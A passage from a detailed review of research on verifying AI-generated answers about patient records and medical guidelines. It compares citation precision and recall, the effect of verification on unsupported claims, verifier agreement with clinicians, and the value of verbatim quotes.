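| Mixtral 8x22B | 58.2% / 33.3% | 49.7% / 45.9% | 61.5% / 32.1% |

All three models had their highest citation recall and lowest citation precision when they answered first, and their lowest recall when they worked from filtered evidence. Compared with writing the answer and citations together, filtering raised precision by 2 to 3 points for two of the models. For Llama 4, it lowered precision by 3 points and recall by 9.

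Soni and Demner-Fushman conclude that limiting the evidence creates a bottleneck, but that is probably only part of the explanation. They also tested a simple rule that used no language model and copied the top-ranked sentences until it reached the word limit. Its recall was 38.0%, higher than that of any model working from filtered evidence. If both used the same ranking, the models were given more essential sentences than they cited.

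Chouhan and Gertz found something similar when they varied how many sentences a search step passed to Llama 3.3 70B. The search step's recall was 0.71 with 10 sentences, 0.81 with 15 and 0.89 with 20, but the recall of the citations in the finished answers hardly changed, at 0.27, 0.25 and 0.28. Chouhan and Gertz suggest that the search step lowered recall by withholding evidence, but their baseline, which passed on the whole excerpt, also had a recall of 0.27. Loosening an early filter does little for citation recall if the model then cites only a few sentences in a short answer.

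UIC used a more elaborate form of answering first. Its model drafts several answers with citations, then uses them to label every source sentence. A sentence counts as essential only if the drafts would lose their support without it. The team reasoned that it is easier to judge what an answer relied on than what is relevant in the abstract. An inherent weakness is that if every draft omits a fact, the sentence containing it won't be labeled essential.

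*UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* states that answering first improved on direct classification, but gives no scores for the direct method. The organisers' experiment is therefore better evidence for answering first, although their models only added citations to a finished answer and did not label the whole note. The paper does document a gain from voting. With seven versions of the pipeline and four votes needed to select a sentence, test F1 was 62.9%, compared with 59.7% for the best single run.

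### The exchange rate between precision and recall

The table compares looser settings with stricter ones. The last column, calculated from precision and recall, is the share of net additions that were in the clinicians' key.

| Change | Recall gained | Precision lost | Recall gained per point of precision | Correct additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale, evidence: majority to any of three | 21.5 | 8.2 | 2.6 | 53% |
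| Yale, evidence: any of three to any of four | 9.1 | 10.1 | 0.9 | 26% |
| UIC, links: four votes of five to three | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 57% |
| UTSA-NLP, evidence: with low thresholds | 45.6 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 38% |
| Organisers, Llama 3.3: together to answer first | 7.0 | 5.8 | 1.2 | 42% |
| Organisers, Llama 4: together to answer first | 5.8 | 5.5 | 1.1 | 35% |
| Organisers, Mixtral: together to answer first | 12.6 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 36% |

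Every looser setting had higher recall and lower precision, a much more consistent pattern than the one across teams. In most cases, recall rose more than precision fell.

The share of added sentences that are correct is a better guide to what a looser setting lets in than the ratio of recall gained to precision lost, because that ratio depends on the starting precision. UTSA-NLP had by far the best ratio, gaining almost 6 points of recall for each point of precision lost, but only 38% of the sentences it added were correct. Its precision was already below 50%, so even this large batch lowered it only a little. UIC had a much worse ratio, although most of its added links were correct, because it started from a precision of 86%.

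In Yale's system, the second step also yielded a smaller share of essential sentences than the first. About half the sentences gained by dropping the majority rule were essential, but only a quarter of those gained by adding a fourth model were. The first few points of recall lost to a strict filter can therefore be recovered with the fewest nonessential sentences.

### Why F1 cannot say which setting is safer

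Most teams chose their settings by F1, which has its own built-in view of when an addition is worthwhile. With *C* correct selections out of *S* and a key of length *K*, F1 is 2*C* ÷ (*S* + *K*). Adding *n* items, of which a share *q* is correct, changes this to 2(*C* + *qn*) ÷ (*S* + *K* + *n*). The new value is higher than the old one exactly when 2*q* is greater than F1, so:

additions raise F1 if *q* > F1 ÷ 2

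At Yale's majority setting, where F1 is 53.4%, adding a batch of sentences raises F1 if more than 27% of them are correct. For UIC's links at four votes, the threshold is 39%. The lower a system's F1, the larger the share of wrong additions that can still raise it, which is hard to justify on medical grounds. Under the rule that weighs the harm of keeping a doubtful claim against the harm of dropping it, a 39% cut-off makes sense only if a wrong link does about two thirds as much harm as a missing one.

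F1 can also be nearly the same at very different settings. In Chouhan and Gertz's search step, average F1 was 0.50 with the ten highest-ranked sentences, 0.49 with twenty and 0.49 with the entire excerpt, while recall rose from 0.71 to 1.00. Someone choosing by F1 would therefore have almost no reason to filter the sentences.

*Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* infers from the higher F1 of the "any vote" rule that missing evidence "appears more harmful" than including extra sentences. The F1 scores can't support this, because nobody measured harm. The conclusion may be right for evidence identification, where the model that writes the answer can ignore extra sentences. It is less convincing for a claim filter, where a wrong link can make an unsupported claim look verified.

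Some extra sentences are also worse than others. In *HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, precision for evidence identification rises from 58.4% to 75.7% if supplementary sentences count as correct. The team takes this as confirmation that its extra sentences were still highly relevant. But clinicians had labelled 24.3% of the selected sentences not-relevant, which is more than half of the extra ones.

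None of these experiments counted unsupported claims at two levels of strictness, and citation scores are a poor substitute for that count. In *UIC at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, Arvan (2025) reports that one system's claims scored 82.0% for faithfulness to the evidence, as judged by a language model, but its citations scored only 51.6%.

### How far to trust 20 development cases

Most of these settings were compared on the same 20 cases, so small differences between them are less reliable than large ones. Yale's majority rule lost 26 of 121 essential sentences that the looser rule kept. This 21-point loss has a margin of error of at least 7 points either way, so it is clearly real, but its size is uncertain. The rescue step's single link could easily be chance. UIC's gain of 4.2 points is small, but if it comes from the test set, it is based on about 1,000 links and is more reliable than its size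 suggests.

The answer key for these cases has also changed. The UTSA team's error counts add up to 138 essential sentences in 2025, while the 2026 scores fit a total of 121, although the notes have 428 sentences in both years. On alignment, Yurt and colleagues scored no higher than 25.7% F1 on the development cases, then 74.8% on the test set with the same method. A difference in the key or the scoring script is a likelier explanation than the one they suspect, which is that the two sets contain different kinds of cases. Yale and UIC scored 88.8% and 86.0% on the same development cases, and their recall values fit a key of 138 links, whereas those of Yurt and colleagues fit 221.

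Some differences between development and test results may also have two causes. The recall of UIC's evidence identification fell from 81.8% in development to 67.0% on the test set, which the team attributes to the new cases. However, the development figure comes from a single run and the test figure from a vote among seven runs, and requiring four votes may also have lowered recall.

Yurt and colleagues provide the clearest test of whether a threshold still works on new patients. For evidence identification, they chose the similarity threshold with the best F1 on the development cases and left it unchanged for the test.

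| Same threshold | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 development cases | 48.6% | 55.4% | 51.7% |
| 47 test cases | 37.9% | 80.7% | 51.6% |

F1 barely changed, but recall rose by 25 points and precision fell by almost 11. The threshold that had selected about 1.1 sentences for every essential one now selected 2.1, perhaps partly because the test excerpts are longer, averaging 34 sentences instead of 21. If a hospital set a threshold using a few of its own records, the filter could be much stricter or looser on later ones, and the hospital would not see the change from F1 alone.

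## Counts of unsupported claims before and after verification

To find out whether verification reduces invented content, researchers have to count unsupported claims in the same answers before and after verification. Few teams have done this. The most detailed count comes from answers about cardiology guidelines, not patient records, and each study of patient records is missing part of the count.

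### Cardiology answers checked against guidelines

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) uses 160 questions about four European Society of Cardiology guidelines, of which 100 describe a patient and 60 ask for facts such as thresholds. GPT-5.4 answers without seeing the guidelines. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, splits the answer into claims, compares each with five guideline passages and labels it supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 then rewrites the answer to correct the refuted claims, and the smaller model checks the new version, for up to three rounds.

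In this pipeline, a claim fails only if the passages contradict it. A claim that the passages neither support nor contradict stays in the answer, whereas a strict filter would delete it.

The main result is that the first pass produced 284 hallucinations, while 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained a genuine error. The first figure counts instances of wrong claims, and the second counts answers. The team ran each of the 160 questions three times with each of four search set-ups, which gives 1,920 final answers. Within a run, all four set-ups started from the same first answer, so there were only 480 first answers, and the same wrong claim could be counted up to four times. The 284 instances came from 59 distinct wrong claims.

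| Unit | First pass | Final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct wrong claims | 59 | not reported |
| Instances of wrong claims | 284 | 49 |
| Answers with a wrong claim | not reported | 32 of 1,920 |

The errors fell from 284 to 49 when instances are counted both before and after verification. This is about a sixfold reduction, smaller than the "order of magnitude" that Masimov and colleagues report. Of the 49 remaining errors, 26 were hallucinations that the pipeline had failed to fix, and its corrections had introduced another 17.

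A manual audit confirmed 284 hallucinations among the 606 instances the verifier had refuted. Of the rest, 235 were consistent with the guidelines, and 87 followed another source or another version of a guideline. Counting every refuted instance as a hallucination would have more than doubled the total.

The audit may have missed some hallucinations. When GPT-5.4 judged the same claims as a second verifier, it also refuted 113 of the 235 instances that the audit had attributed to verifier error. If the audit was wrong about all 113, there were 397 hallucinations at first pass. A practising internist reviewed only the claims that the audit had marked as hallucinations, so this review could lower the count but not raise it. However, both models had the same instructions and passages, so they may have made the same mistakes. Masimov and colleagues plan to re-examine these cases.

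### Errors that the verifier accepted

The 1.7% includes only errors that the verifier was still refuting when the process ended. To estimate how many errors it had accepted, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing either model's verdict and found five wrong. The sample included all 11 claims, out of 300, that the second verifier had refuted. Corrected for this oversampling, the estimated error rate among accepted claims is 3.2% (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%).

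At that rate, about 450 of the 14,274 accepted claims would be wrong, with a range from 95 to 963. The verifier may therefore have accepted more wrong claims than the 284 it caught. An estimated 450 errors in 1,920 answers would be about one for every four answers, so 1.7% is not the share of final answers that contain an error. The five errors in the sample were all small deviations, and two gave a heart-rate threshold as 175 beats per minute instead of 170.

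Masimov and colleagues propose accepting a claim only if both verifiers accept it. They expect this to catch four of the five errors with some loss of recall, but haven't tested it. The blind sample gives a rough idea of the loss. Of the 11 accepted claims that the second verifier refuted, three were wrong and eight were correct, so the rule would reject almost three correct claims for each error, though the eight are less than 3% of the 300 claims. The second verifier labeled the fourth error unverifiable, so the rule would also have to reject claims that lack support but aren't refuted. The study doesn't report how many correct claims this would lose.

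Running the pipeline several times also catches more errors. A single run flagged 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct hallucinations, and three runs together flagged 71% to 80%. Masimov and colleagues attribute the difference to randomness in the models' output. But each run began with a newly written answer, so a run may have failed to flag some claims because its answer didn't contain them.

### What correction did to true claims

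The cardiology study did not measure completeness, so it can't show how many relevant facts the final answers left out. It does trace what happened to 75 distinct claims that were correct but that the verifier refuted:

- 15 became wrong through rewriting;
- 17 became weaker or narrower, until the verifier stopped objecting;
- 18 ended up correct;
- 12 stayed as they were;
- 8 were still under objection at the end;
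- 5 had different outcomes in different runs.

Correction therefore damaged 32 of the 75 claims. A system that rewrites claims can lose recall by weakening them, and a count of the remaining claims would not show that loss.

### Rewriting false facts in cancer answers

Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) also rewrote failed claims in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, a study from a radiation oncology department. GPT-4o answered 215 questions, given passages from medical guidelines. It then split the answers into 1,825 facts, checked each against newly retrieved passages, rewrote those it judged false in up to three loops, and revised the answers accordingly. Medically trained raters compared the original and revised answers. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

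| Questions | Answers | Better | Worse | False facts detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to tune the system | 50 | 10 | 4 | 78% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 60 | 6 | 0 | 47% |
| Real tumour board cases | 40 | 20 | 3 | 46% |
| Neurology | 65 | 5 | 2 | 52% |

In total, 41 answers improved and nine got worse. The study does not report how many false facts remained in the final answers, but the verifier missed about half of the false facts outside the tuning set. The 80% hallucination detection rate in the abstract is for a different model, MedGemma 27B, on the tuning questions. GPT-4o detected 50% of hallucinations on those questions and 25% in the tumour board cases.

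Vladika and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1, score completeness on the 50 tuning questions. GPT-4o's answers averaged 93 out of 100 before fact-checking and 92 after, so there is no sign of a substantial loss. However, 56% of these answers hadn't changed, which would hide a loss in the others. In the tumour board cases, 80% of answers changed, but the researchers report no completeness scores for them.

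The team also varied how readily the verifier flagged facts as false. With no worked examples in the prompt, 95% of its "false" verdicts were right, but it caught only 44% of the false facts. With four examples, it caught 78%, but only 61% of its "false" verdicts were right. The team chose four examples because the rewriting step could dismiss false alarms. It usually did, but in the tumour board cases, 17% of the true facts wrongly flagged by the verifier became false when rewritten, which is consistent with one fact out of six. In the cardiology study, the figure was 15 out of 75, or 20%.

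This kind of fact-checking corrects claims but isn't designed to find missing ones. On AMEGA, a benchmark that scores answers against 1,337 criteria from medical guidelines, it raised GPT-4o's score by 1.1 points. Having GPT-4o criticise and revise its own answer raised the score by 2.9 points, perhaps because general feedback can also prompt a model to add what it left out. Small models, however, gained more from fact-checking.

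### From guidelines to patient records

*SentryLine* (Kumar, Najpande and colleagues, 2026), a third guideline study, compared a system that verifies its answers about cancer guidelines with simpler systems that don't. On factual questions, with DeepSeek-R1 writing the answers, 2.6% of the verified answers were incorrect, compared with 5.1% for the best of the simpler systems. These percentages fit one and two wrong answers out of 39, so the difference is a single answer. The systems also searched the guidelines in different ways, so the difference may not come from verification.

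These three results may not carry over to patient records. Recommendations in guidelines are explicit, and Masimov and colleagues checked every table and figure in their collection by hand. Clinicians' notes leave more to inference, so a verifier has more chances to reject a true claim.

In the questions about individual patients, the cardiology pipeline also didn't check claims about the patient. It labelled them unverifiable and left them in the answer, because a guideline can't confirm what happened to one person. A filter for patient records has to check those claims. The cardiology pipeline would have left in the invented explanation that the 88-year-old woman got antibiotics as a precaution.

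### Hospital summaries checked against the record

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) checked summaries of patient records from MIMIC-III. A fine-tuned Llama model wrote the summaries, and a separate module checked 3,786 facts from 104 of them. The module breaks each summary and its source record into facts with an entity, an attribute, a value and a time, and pairs each summary fact with the most similar fact in the record. It then applies rules about negation, numbers, the order of events and other kinds of consistency. It labels any fact that breaks a rule "not supported".

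The module only labels facts, so the study has no count of unsupported claims after correction. But the module's error rates show what would happen if a filter deleted every fact labeled unsupported.

| | Supported facts | Unsupported facts | Unsupported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summaries | 2,842 | 944 | 24.9% |
| After deletion | 2,340 | 288 | 11.0% |

Deletion would remove 656 unsupported facts and 502 supported ones. The summaries would lose 18% of their supported facts, and one in nine of the remaining facts would still be unsupported.

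These figures are hard to reconcile with the clinicians' ratings in the same study. The summaries averaged nine unsupported facts each, yet 65 of the 104 got the top score for factual accuracy, which the rating guide defines as fully supported. Either the clinicians overlooked many errors or the two evaluations used different standards.

One rule, that pneumonia implies antibiotics, could cause true facts to be deleted. If a summary mentions the pneumonia but omits the antibiotics listed in the record, the module reports a failure. Deleting the pneumonia would then remove a correct diagnosis without adding the missing treatment.

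Zeba and colleagues also removed the rules one at a time, which could have shown how much each one lowers recall. They report that recall fell every time, for instance from 82.3% to 71.0% without the negation rule. This can't be right if a fact fails whenever it breaks any rule, because removing a rule could then only let more facts through, and recall would rise or stay the same.

In this study, recall is the share of the summaries' supported facts that the module accepted. It doesn't include facts that the summaries left out. The clinicians gave 60 summaries the top score for completeness, but they rated them before any deletions.

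### VERGE: a second look at failed findings

*VERGE*, which presents a system for finding symptoms of early-onset colorectal cancer in clinical notes, reports a before-and-after comparison on 578 notes from 326 patients of a health system in Dallas. For each note, VERGE decides whether it documents each of six symptoms and a family history of the disease. Because VERGE outputs these decisions rather than written answers, an unsupported claim here is a finding that it reports but the clinician who labelled the notes did not find.

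The test set has 4,033 pairs of a note and a finding, and the clinician marked 702 findings as present. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall.

| | Correct findings | Unsupported findings | Missed findings | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before verification | 495 | 153 | 207 | 76.4% | 70.5% |
| After verification and refinement | 493 | 88 | 209 | 84.9% | 70.2% |

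Verification removed a net 65 unsupported findings and lost only two correct ones. A simpler rule-based system had almost the same precision (84.6%) but a recall of 61.3%, so it found about 63 fewer documented findings. High precision on clinical notes therefore doesn't require such low recall, at least for a short list of findings.

Of the 367 claims that the verifier sent for refinement, 222 had problems with clinical meaning or context, and only eight cited text that was not in the note. A filter that only checked whether the quotation exists would therefore miss most of these errors. In one note, for example, the system reported abdominal pain, but the passage it quoted accurately was about bright red blood after a bowel movement, which is rectal bleeding.

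The search for missed symptoms was less successful. The verifier sent back 189 negative findings because it found text that seemed to contradict them, but overall recall didn't rise. The team then rechecked the 571 negative findings with the lowest model confidence. This recovered five of the 53 missed findings among them and added 35 false ones.

The five-round limit may also have influenced the result. A claim goes through another round only if its label has just changed, so a claim that uses all five rounds ends with the opposite of its original label. After four or six rounds, it would have its original label. The label changes add up to 133, but only 80 claims settled on a changed label, so about 50 of the changes must come from claims that never settled. The system flagged those claims for human review.

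### UIC's 2025 answers

Arvan reports the share of unsupported claims in written answers about patient records only after revision. GPT-4o selected the evidence, wrote answers to the 100 test questions of ArchEHR-QA 2025 and revised any that failed a check of structure, citations and length. The check did not cover whether the record supported each claim. A separate language model then classified 82.0% of the claims as supported, leaving 18.0% unsupported. Arvan reports no review by a clinician.

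The citation score for the same answers was 51.6%, but that score measures agreement with the clinicians' key, not whether the claims are supported. The 82.0% doesn't count omissions, so an answer that made only one claim would score 100% if that claim were supported, however much it left out.

In one example from the paper, a patient's cultures had grown a fungus, and the answer stated that antifungal therapy began after doctors had confirmed the findings. The judge found no support for this claim. If the note mentions both events but not their order, only the word "after" is unsupported, and deleting the whole claim would also remove the true statement that the patient received antifungal therapy.

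### Deleting or rewriting failed claims

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared three rules for repairing claims that failed verification. They applied each rule to the same 916 answers, which a detector had flagged and which contained 7,926 claims. The texts aren't medical, and most are descriptions that a model wrote from structured data. The first rule deletes the claim. The second replaces it with a passage from the source, or deletes it if no passage fits. The third has a model rewrite the claim, then tries replacement and finally deletion if the new version fails a check. Language models from different families then judged whether each repaired answer still contained unsupported content.

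| Rule for failed claims | Claims kept | Answers with unsupported content, Qwen as judge | Same, Llama as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% |

Rewriting kept 17 percentage points more of the claims than deletion did, but left unsupported content in 5 to 11 points more of the answers. The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the size of these differences. A third judge, a Gemma model, ranked the methods the same way but found unsupported content in at least 94% of the answers under every rule. None of the judges agreed well with the human annotations.

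According to the human annotations, many of the deleted claims were sound. Among the claims that Mulakkayala and colleagues could match to the annotations, the verifier rejected 1,035 unsupported claims and 1,549 sound ones. Deleting them all removes 86% of the unsupported claims but also 27% of the sound ones. This is 1.5 sound claims lost for each unsupported one removed, compared with about 0.8 for the MIMIC-III module.

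Rewriting helps most when a claim is partly right. One answer stated that a woman had been arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison. The source supported the prison term but not the date. Deleting the claim removed both, while rewriting it kept the prison term. Replacing a claim with source text can introduce an unrelated statement. In one restaurant description, a complaint about the menu replaced a claim about the ambience. The program still counted this as a kept claim, so the figures for kept claims overstate how much useful content survived.

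The main gap in this comparison is again completeness, because Mulakkayala and colleagues measured how much text and how many claims remained, but not whether the answers still contained what a reader needed.

For patient records, rewriting could recover some facts that the record only implies, such as the reason for the second procedure in the ERCP case. The cardiology results suggest checking the new wording against the record and comparing it with the original claim to make sure it hasn't become weaker. None of the studies on patient records has applied both deletion and rewriting to the same answers and counted both the remaining unsupported claims and the missing relevant facts.

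## Tests of the verifier, citations and quotes against expert judgement

A filter deletes every claim its verifier rejects, so it loses a true claim whenever the verifier rejects one that a clinician would accept. Such errors made up almost two fifths of the verifier's refutations in the cardiology study. Testing a verifier on patient records takes more work, because clinicians have to search each record to judge whether it supports a claim.

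### VeriFact and the clinicians' labels

In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on the records of 100 patients from MIMIC-III. Each patient had two versions of the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that recounts the stay. A clinician wrote one for the original summary, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote the other from the patient's other notes. The researchers split both versions into sentences and, separately, into atomic claims. This gave 13,290 "propositions" to check, 9,108 of them atomic claims.

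For each proposition, the VeriFact system searches the patient's notes, excluding the discharge summary, for up to 50 related facts. The same Llama model then chooses one of three labels:

- *Supported*: the record fully supports the proposition;
- *Not Supported*: the record contradicts it, fails to support it or supports only part of it;
- *Not Addressed*: the record doesn't mention it.

Three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each proposition using the same notes. The majority label became the reference, and other physicians settled the 478 cases where all three disagreed. The first round took 1,618 hours, or almost two and a half minutes per label. At that pace, a clinician would need about 24 minutes to check an answer with ten claims against a full record.

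*MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), the documentation for the dataset's current release on PhysioNet, reports 13,070 propositions, 220 fewer than the 2025 preprint. The likely reason is that the release leaves out propositions that repeat the exact wording of another one from the same document, but the documentation doesn't mention the older figure.

On narratives written by Llama, VeriFact at its best settings matched the reference on 88.8% of atomic claims and 92.7% of sentences. Pairs of clinicians agreed with each other on 88.5% of claims and 84.7% of sentences. Chung and colleagues take this as a sign that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. According to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026), VeriFact's agreement is 93.2% in the journal version.

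The comparison sets agreement with a majority against agreement between two individuals, so it is not like for like. If two clinicians choose one label and the third chooses another, only one of the three pairs agrees, but two of the three clinicians match the majority. Leaving aside three-way splits, if pairs agree at a rate *a*, a clinician matches the majority at a rate of (1 + *a*) ÷ 2, which is about 94% for atomic claims and 92% for sentences. These figures overstate the clinicians' performance, because each clinician's vote helps to decide the majority. VeriFact's figures are also inflated, because they are the best of 72 combinations of settings, picked using the same reference labels. VeriFact is probably about as good as a clinician on sentences, and may be somewhat worse on atomic claims, the unit that filters usually check.

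Overall agreement also doesn't distinguish between accepting unsupported claims and rejecting supported ones. Suppose 950 of 1,000 claims are supported. A verifier that accepts everything agrees with the clinicians on 95% of claims but catches none of the unsupported ones. A verifier that catches all 50 unsupported claims but rejects 80 supported ones agrees on only 92%. Most propositions in Llama's narratives were supported, so 92.7% agreement alone doesn't establish that VeriFact would make a good filter.

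Agreement was lower on the narratives written by clinicians. Pairs of clinicians agreed on 73.3% of atomic claims and 66.6% of sentences. VeriFact often confused the two negative labels, and even with these merged, it matched the reference on only 79.2% of claims and 78.5% of sentences. The clinicians who wrote the narratives had talked to patients and could read ward notes that MIMIC-III doesn't contain, so the available record couldn't support many statements that were presumably true. A filter would delete these statements, and it would also delete a new patient's history if the old records had not arrived.

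The breadth of the search made a large difference as well. On atomic claims from the clinicians' narratives, with the negative labels merged, one set-up's agreement with the reference rose from 0.43 to 0.61 when it retrieved 50 facts instead of 5. (This measure corrects for agreement by chance.)

### What a "Not Supported" label would delete

At least one clinician chose "Not Supported" for 3,402 propositions. The published agreement rates imply that all three chose it for only about 6% of these. Some of the disagreement was over whether to choose "Not Addressed" instead, which wouldn't affect a filter that deletes propositions with either label. But "Not Supported" also covers different problems, from a contradiction to a statement with one unsupported detail.

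Chung and colleagues give the example of a 77-year-old man with a bile duct infection. VeriFact split Llama's account of his hospital stay into 30 atomic claims and accepted 27. One of the three rejected claims was that doctors had intubated him because of worsening septic shock. According to the nursing notes, they intubated him for a procedure. The claim gives the wrong reason, but he was intubated, so deleting it removes a correct fact along with the error.

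VeriFact also rejected a claimed history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, because the retrieved facts didn't mention it. By the definitions above, the label should have been "Not Addressed", which VeriFact gave to the third rejected claim, that the man had been vomiting. Llama may have invented both details, or the search may have missed the notes they came from, but a filter would delete them in either case.

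VeriFact is therefore strict in a different sense from Neural's alignment pipeline, which does not allow inference. VeriFact's judge may interpret facts from several notes together, so it can accept a claim that no sentence states directly, but the record must support every part of the claim. A filter can apply either rule or both. Neural's rule would delete "liver function did not improve" in the ERCP case, while VeriFact's might not. VeriFact's rule would delete a correct diagnosis with a wrong date.

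Splitting text into atomic claims reduces the second kind of loss but can introduce errors. One of Llama's narratives listed several tests, followed by several conditions they had ruled out. The splitter turned this into a claim that a heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, which a heart ultrasound can't detect. But in clinicians' prose, 19.8% of whole sentences were too vague or incomplete to be true or false, or were instructions or questions, compared with 0.4% of the atomic claims.

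### How the splitter changes the count

Munnangi and colleagues asked four models to split clinical notes into facts, and some produced 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as others. This difference alone can change the share of claims that are unsupported. If an answer has one wrong detail, 20% of its claims are unsupported when it is split into five claims, but only 8% when it is split into thirteen.

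More facts didn't mean better coverage. The smaller open models often left out important clinical details or invented others, and some repeated themselves endlessly. Clinical sentences are also hard to divide without losing the connections between facts. For example, a single sentence in a radiology report describes a bulge at the top of the left chest as the remains of a slowly resolving haematoma, a collection of blood.

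Munnangi and colleagues scored both the accuracy and the coverage of these lists by judging, yes or no, whether one text completely follows from the other. "There is a pleural effusion on the left side" follows from a note that a left pleural effusion has increased, so it passes. The reverse fails because the first sentence doesn't mention an increase. Partial support counts as no support, so if a note's sentence contains three findings and the list has two of them, the sentence counts as not covered. A version of the score gives more weight to sentences with more facts, but a sentence with one missing fact still gets no credit for the rest. GPT-4o's 79% coverage on discharge summaries may therefore understate how many individual facts it captured.

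GPT-4o also answered this question for all 987,266 text pairs in the dataset, including pairs that contained its own lists. As a check, clinical experts labelled 1,036 of these pairs, about one in a thousand. The team found that RoBERTa, an older type of language model, was consistently worse at such judgements than leading models like GPT-4o. A score based on matching medical terms did not track the experts' judgements well either.

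### Verbatim quotes

A quotation seems easier to check, because a program can confirm that the words are in the source. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested how useful such quotes are. They had fourteen models answer 222 synthetic questions about four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. All the models received the same guideline sections and had to answer in two or three short sentences, with a short quote for each claim.

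A program then checked whether each quote was in the cited section, allowing for small differences in formatting and an ellipsis. Finally, DeepSeek V4 Flash judged whether the quotes supported all, part or none of the claim. A "claim" is a whole sentence that makes at least one clinical assertion, so many claims contain several details.

Claude Opus 5 made 658 claims and attached a verbatim quote to 645 of them, or 98.0%. The judge found full support for 244, partial support for 399 and no support for two. This gives two very different support rates for claims with a quote:

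- strict: 244 ÷ 645 = 37.8%
- lenient: (244 + 399) ÷ 645 = 99.7%

Of the 658 claims, 37.1% were fully supported. A filter that required full support would discard the other 414 (62.9%). Accepting partial support as well would reduce the number discarded to 15 (2.3%).

The next table shows, for seven of the models, the share of all claims that each rule would discard. For the last column, when a claim was partly supported, DeepSeek V4 Flash looked for the missing evidence in the sections each model had been given.

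| Model | Verbatim quote required | Partial support enough | Full support required | Full support, after a search for missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.9% | 1.1% | 21.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 24.4% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 0.2% | 26.5% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.4% | 2.6% | 28.0% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 2.3% | 62.9% | 14.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.1% | 2.7% | 66.9% | 11.6% |
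| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.5% | 53.0% | 75.1% | 61.4% |

Checking that a quote matches the source catches models that can't copy reliably, such as Haiku 4.5, but almost every claim by the stronger models passes, whether or not the quote supports the whole claim. Requiring full support is much stricter and would remove at least a fifth of every model's claims.

One of Opus 5's partly supported claims was that a pregnant patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily, from the twelfth week, to lower her risk of preeclampsia. The quote supports the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but not the twelfth week. A full-support rule would delete the whole recommendation because the timing is unsupported. A partial-support rule would keep it, but would also keep it if the timing were invented.

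### How much of the loss better quoting could prevent

The search for missing evidence found a passage for 316 of the 414 claims by Opus 5 that the strict rule would discard. Most of the 414 probably needed a longer or second quote, not deletion. The count of 316 may be too high, because a program confirmed that the new passages were in the guidelines, but no second judge confirmed that they supported the claims. Nearly all of Opus 5's original quotes had passed the same weak test.

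The instructions also contributed to the loss. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a passage supporting every point of a claim instead of a short passage, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 54.0%. Part of this increase may be chance, because two repeat runs with the original instructions gave 43.4% and 43.2%. Compared with the average of the three original-instruction runs, the gain is about 13 points. Even with the new instructions, the strict rule would discard 46% of the claims.

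Sentence length explains only a little of the difference between models. Longer sentences contain more details to support, and more than half of Opus 5's claims with quotes had at least 35 words, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. If Opus 5 had written the same mix of lengths as GPT-5.4 but kept its own support rate at each length, its strict rate would have been about 45% instead of 38%, still below GPT-5.4's 77%.

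All these figures are for guidelines and questions the researchers generated from the guidelines' text. Discharge summaries are terser, so a short quote from one may cover even less of what an answer says in plain language. For example, "LFTs and bilirubin continued an upward trend" is an accurate quote, but a patient couldn't use it to check a sentence about liver function.

### Checking the judge

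The strict rates depend on the judge. Zhang and colleagues compared its verdicts on 70 pairs of a claim and its quotes with those of two human annotators, who were both authors on the paper and didn't see the judge's labels. Both annotators found full support in all 30 pairs that the judge had accepted. Of the 40 that it had rejected as partly supported or worse, one annotator found full support in four and the other in six. The judge's errors in identifying full support were therefore all false rejections, but with only 30 accepted pairs, a false acceptance rate of up to about 10% could have gone unnoticed.

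This means that a filter discards some claims whose quotes were adequate. Of the 30 pairs labelled "partially supported", one annotator upgraded four to full support and the other upgraded five. If the same proportions held for Opus 5's 399 partly supported claims, another 53 to 67 would have full support, and the strict rule should discard about 53% to 55% of its claims instead of 63%. This correction is rough because the sample is small and covered several models.

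Replacing the judge changes the result by a similar amount. The table shows three judges' verdicts on the same 645 claims by Opus 5.

| Judge | Full support | Partial support | None or contradicted | Share of all 658 claims discarded by a full-support rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 244 | 399 | 2 | 62.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 251 | 391 | 3 | 61.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 191 | 425 | 29 | 71.0% |

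Grok 4.3 was stricter with every model, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash the strict support rate fell from 73.5% to 53.6%. A hospital that changed its verifier could therefore lose many more claims, even if it kept the same rule, prompt and answering model.

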